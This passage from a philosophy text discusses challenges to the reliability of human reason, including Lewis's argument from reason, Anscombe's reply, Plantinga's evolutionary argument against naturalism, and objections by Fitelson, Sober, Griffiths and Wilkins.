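Stich's reply leaves room for many errors, but the experiments still do not show that people lack reason. Psychologists found that the 7 matters by working out which cards could break the rule, and the students can usually follow the explanation. If human reasoning were worthless, the reasoning that identified the mistakes would be worthless too. A student who changes her answer because she sees that an A behind the 7 would break the rule is using reason in the strict sense.

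The experiments count against the claim that humans lack reason altogether. They do not refute Hume's narrower claim that reason in the strict sense does not produce our expectations about unobserved things. They also cannot show that reason as a whole can be trusted, because the experimenters have to rely on reason themselves, and no experiment could reveal a mistake that everyone makes and nobody can detect.

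### Lewis and Anscombe

Other critics of reason start from its origins. In *Miracles* (1947), the British writer C. S. Lewis argued against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. The argument, in the version he reached after revising it, is roughly this:

1. Nobody has inferred a belief rationally if non-rational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, non-rational causes, such as movements of atoms in the brain, fully explain every belief.
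3. So if naturalism is true, nobody has inferred any belief rationally, including naturalism.

Elizabeth Anscombe criticised the original version of Lewis's argument at a meeting in Oxford in 1948. Lewis had written of "irrational" causes, but she pointed out that only some causes of belief, such as wishful thinking, tend to produce mistakes. The firing of a nerve cell is non-rational, but that is no reason to expect a mistake. She also asked what Lewis meant by saying that reasoning might never be valid. People learn the difference between valid and invalid arguments from examples of both, and naturalism does not remove that difference.

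Anscombe's main objection was that "why" questions can have different kinds of answer. Someone who asks "Why do you think he is ill?" may want the evidence for the belief or its causes. She thought a man's belief was rational, whatever caused it, if he had good reasons for it and they really were his reasons.

Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition and distinguished two uses of "because". The word gives a cause in "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster yesterday" and evidence in "Grandfather must be ill because he has not got up yet". Lewis argued that when someone reasons, seeing the evidence must itself cause the belief, and that a purely physical explanation rules this out.

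The weak point in Lewis's argument is the word "fully". When someone enters 7 + 5 in a calculator, the circuits explain why it displays 12. But it also displays 12 because seven and five make twelve, since engineers designed the circuits to follow the arithmetic. If a brain is arranged in a similar way, someone's belief can be explained both physically and by her evidence. A defender of Lewis can then ask what arranged the brain. Naturalists answer that natural selection did, and Plantinga's argument starts from that answer.

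### Plantinga's argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga first published his argument in the early 1990s. He accepts that human beings may have evolved, but he thinks that nobody can reasonably believe both this and naturalism. The steps are:

1. Natural selection favours creatures because of how they behave. Their beliefs matter only if they affect behaviour.
2. False beliefs can produce useful behaviour as well as true ones can.
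3. So, given naturalism and evolution, the probability that human faculties are reliable is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
4. Anyone who accepts this about her own faculties has a reason to doubt that they are reliable.
5. So she has a reason to doubt all her beliefs, including her beliefs in naturalism and evolution.

To support step 2, Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger. Paul might run away because he wants to live and believes that tigers are dangerous. But he would also escape if he wanted to be eaten, thought this tiger was unlikely to eat him, and ran off to look for one that would.

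For step 4, he compares the believer to someone who learns she has taken a drug that ruins most people's judgement. She cannot reassure herself by thinking it over, because the drug may have affected that thinking too.

Plantinga avoids the conclusion by rejecting naturalism. He thinks God made human faculties reliable, perhaps by guiding evolution. A sceptic can use steps 1 to 5 without appealing to God.

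### Whether false beliefs could work as well as true ones

Paul's strange beliefs and desires save him from one tiger, but he also has to act on them in other situations. Suppose a woman believes that bread is poisonous and wants to be poisoned. She will eat bread and thrive, but she will also eat a death cap if she recognises one. To stay alive, she would need a new false belief to cancel out her desire in each new situation. True beliefs combined with ordinary desires guide action well without such coincidences.

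Plantinga has a better example, in which people believe that everything is a witch. They think "that witch is a tiger" and run away, so their beliefs are false but always useful. But this works only because they are right about which things are tigers, so selection has still given them a good deal of accuracy.

Stich gives a real case in which selection seems to favour error. When rats ate food with a distinctive taste and experimenters then made them ill with radiation, the rats avoided that taste afterwards, even if the illness came twelve hours later. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats do not come from distinctive food, so rats that avoid a taste for this reason would usually be wrong about what made them ill.

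Such a habit can still be useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that food causes one in ten of a rat's illnesses, and that the rat loses 1 unit by avoiding a harmless food and 100 by eating a poisonous one again. Over ten illnesses, a rat that always avoids the food loses 9 units, and one that never does loses 100. But the cautious rat need not believe anything false. If it correctly judged that the food had a one-in-ten chance of being poisonous, it should still avoid it.

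In 2021 Chetan Prakash, the American psychologist Donald Hoffman and colleagues published a theorem comparing creatures that act on the likeliest state of the world with creatures that perceive only how much each option is worth to their survival. As the number of things a creature can perceive grows, the probability that the second kind does better approaches 1. Suppose a mushroom is 60 per cent likely to be harmless and 40 per cent likely to be deadly. A creature that settles on "harmless" will eat it, and one that weighs the danger will not. This is a good reason to weigh risks, but a creature can do that while judging the probabilities accurately. The theorem also averages over all the ways the world could reward behaviour, and nobody has shown that these are equally likely.

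### How low the probability is

Plantinga considers the case in which people's beliefs have no effect on what they do. Selection could not then improve those beliefs, so he supposes that each is as likely to be true as false. On that assumption, the probability that at least three quarters of 1,000 independent beliefs are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸. If each belief instead has a 0.8 chance of being true, the probability is more than 0.999. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to each belief. Beliefs are also not independent, since many come from the same eyes and the same habits of inference.

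The American philosophers Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober criticised the estimate in 1998, pointing out that selection can favour only variants that actually occur. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting at them because no zebra ever had a machine gun, not because shooting would work less well. Similarly, Plantinga can describe many odd combinations of belief and desire that would save Paul, but this does not show that any of them ever existed for selection to favour.

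They also objected to treating reliability as all or nothing. Someone may have good evidence that people are reliable about tigers but unreliable about probability, as the Linda experiments suggest. A reason to doubt that 90 per cent of a person's beliefs are true need not be a reason to doubt that half of them are.

Their third objection was that a claim can be improbable given some of the evidence but reasonable to believe given all of it. A lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning, but an owner who reads that her ticket has won need not doubt it. People likewise have a great deal of evidence about their faculties besides the fact that they evolved.

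Plantinga can answer that this evidence comes from the faculties in question, as in the drug case. But he needs a reason to think that evolution is like the drug. The woman who took it knows from other people's cases that it ruins judgement, whereas his only evidence about evolution is a probability estimate that Fitelson and Sober dispute. If he says instead that nobody knows the probability, the doubt comes from the demand that people show their faculties are reliable before using them, and no longer from evolution.

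A sceptic who accepts Plantinga's conclusion also has to doubt the biology and the probabilities that led to it. Like Hume's sceptic, she can reply that she is only using her opponents' premises. They can then give up whichever premise they find least plausible, and the estimate in step 3 is much easier to give up than all their beliefs.

### Whether evolution could vindicate reason

Some philosophers argue instead that if true beliefs usually help creatures survive, evolution gives people a reason to trust their faculties. The Australian philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins argue that this works for common-sense beliefs about things like food and predators, since a creature that gets these badly wrong will not survive long. Natural selection did not favor true beliefs about atoms, but people used their ordinary abilities to develop and test scientific methods, so Griffiths and Wilkins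 think trust in science can rest on trust in common sense.

This argument uses biology, which people learned by reasoning, so it is epistemically circular. Some philosophers conclude that reflection on the origins of reason ends in a stalemate, because the case against reason undermines itself and the case for it assumes what it is meant to prove. But the two cases are not equally weak, because someone who trusts her reasoning can accept the favourable account and go on trusting it, whereas if she accepts Plantinga's estimate, she seems to have to stop. As with Ann's rule for predicting loaves, the test could have gone the other way, but reason's passing it will not persuade anyone who doubts the biology.

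Even if natural selection favoured reliable reasoning, that does not show that the next loaf of bread will nourish us. Selection kept the habits that worked for our ancestors in the conditions they met. Creatures with the same ancestors would have the same habits whether bread continued to nourish them or became poisonous tomorrow.
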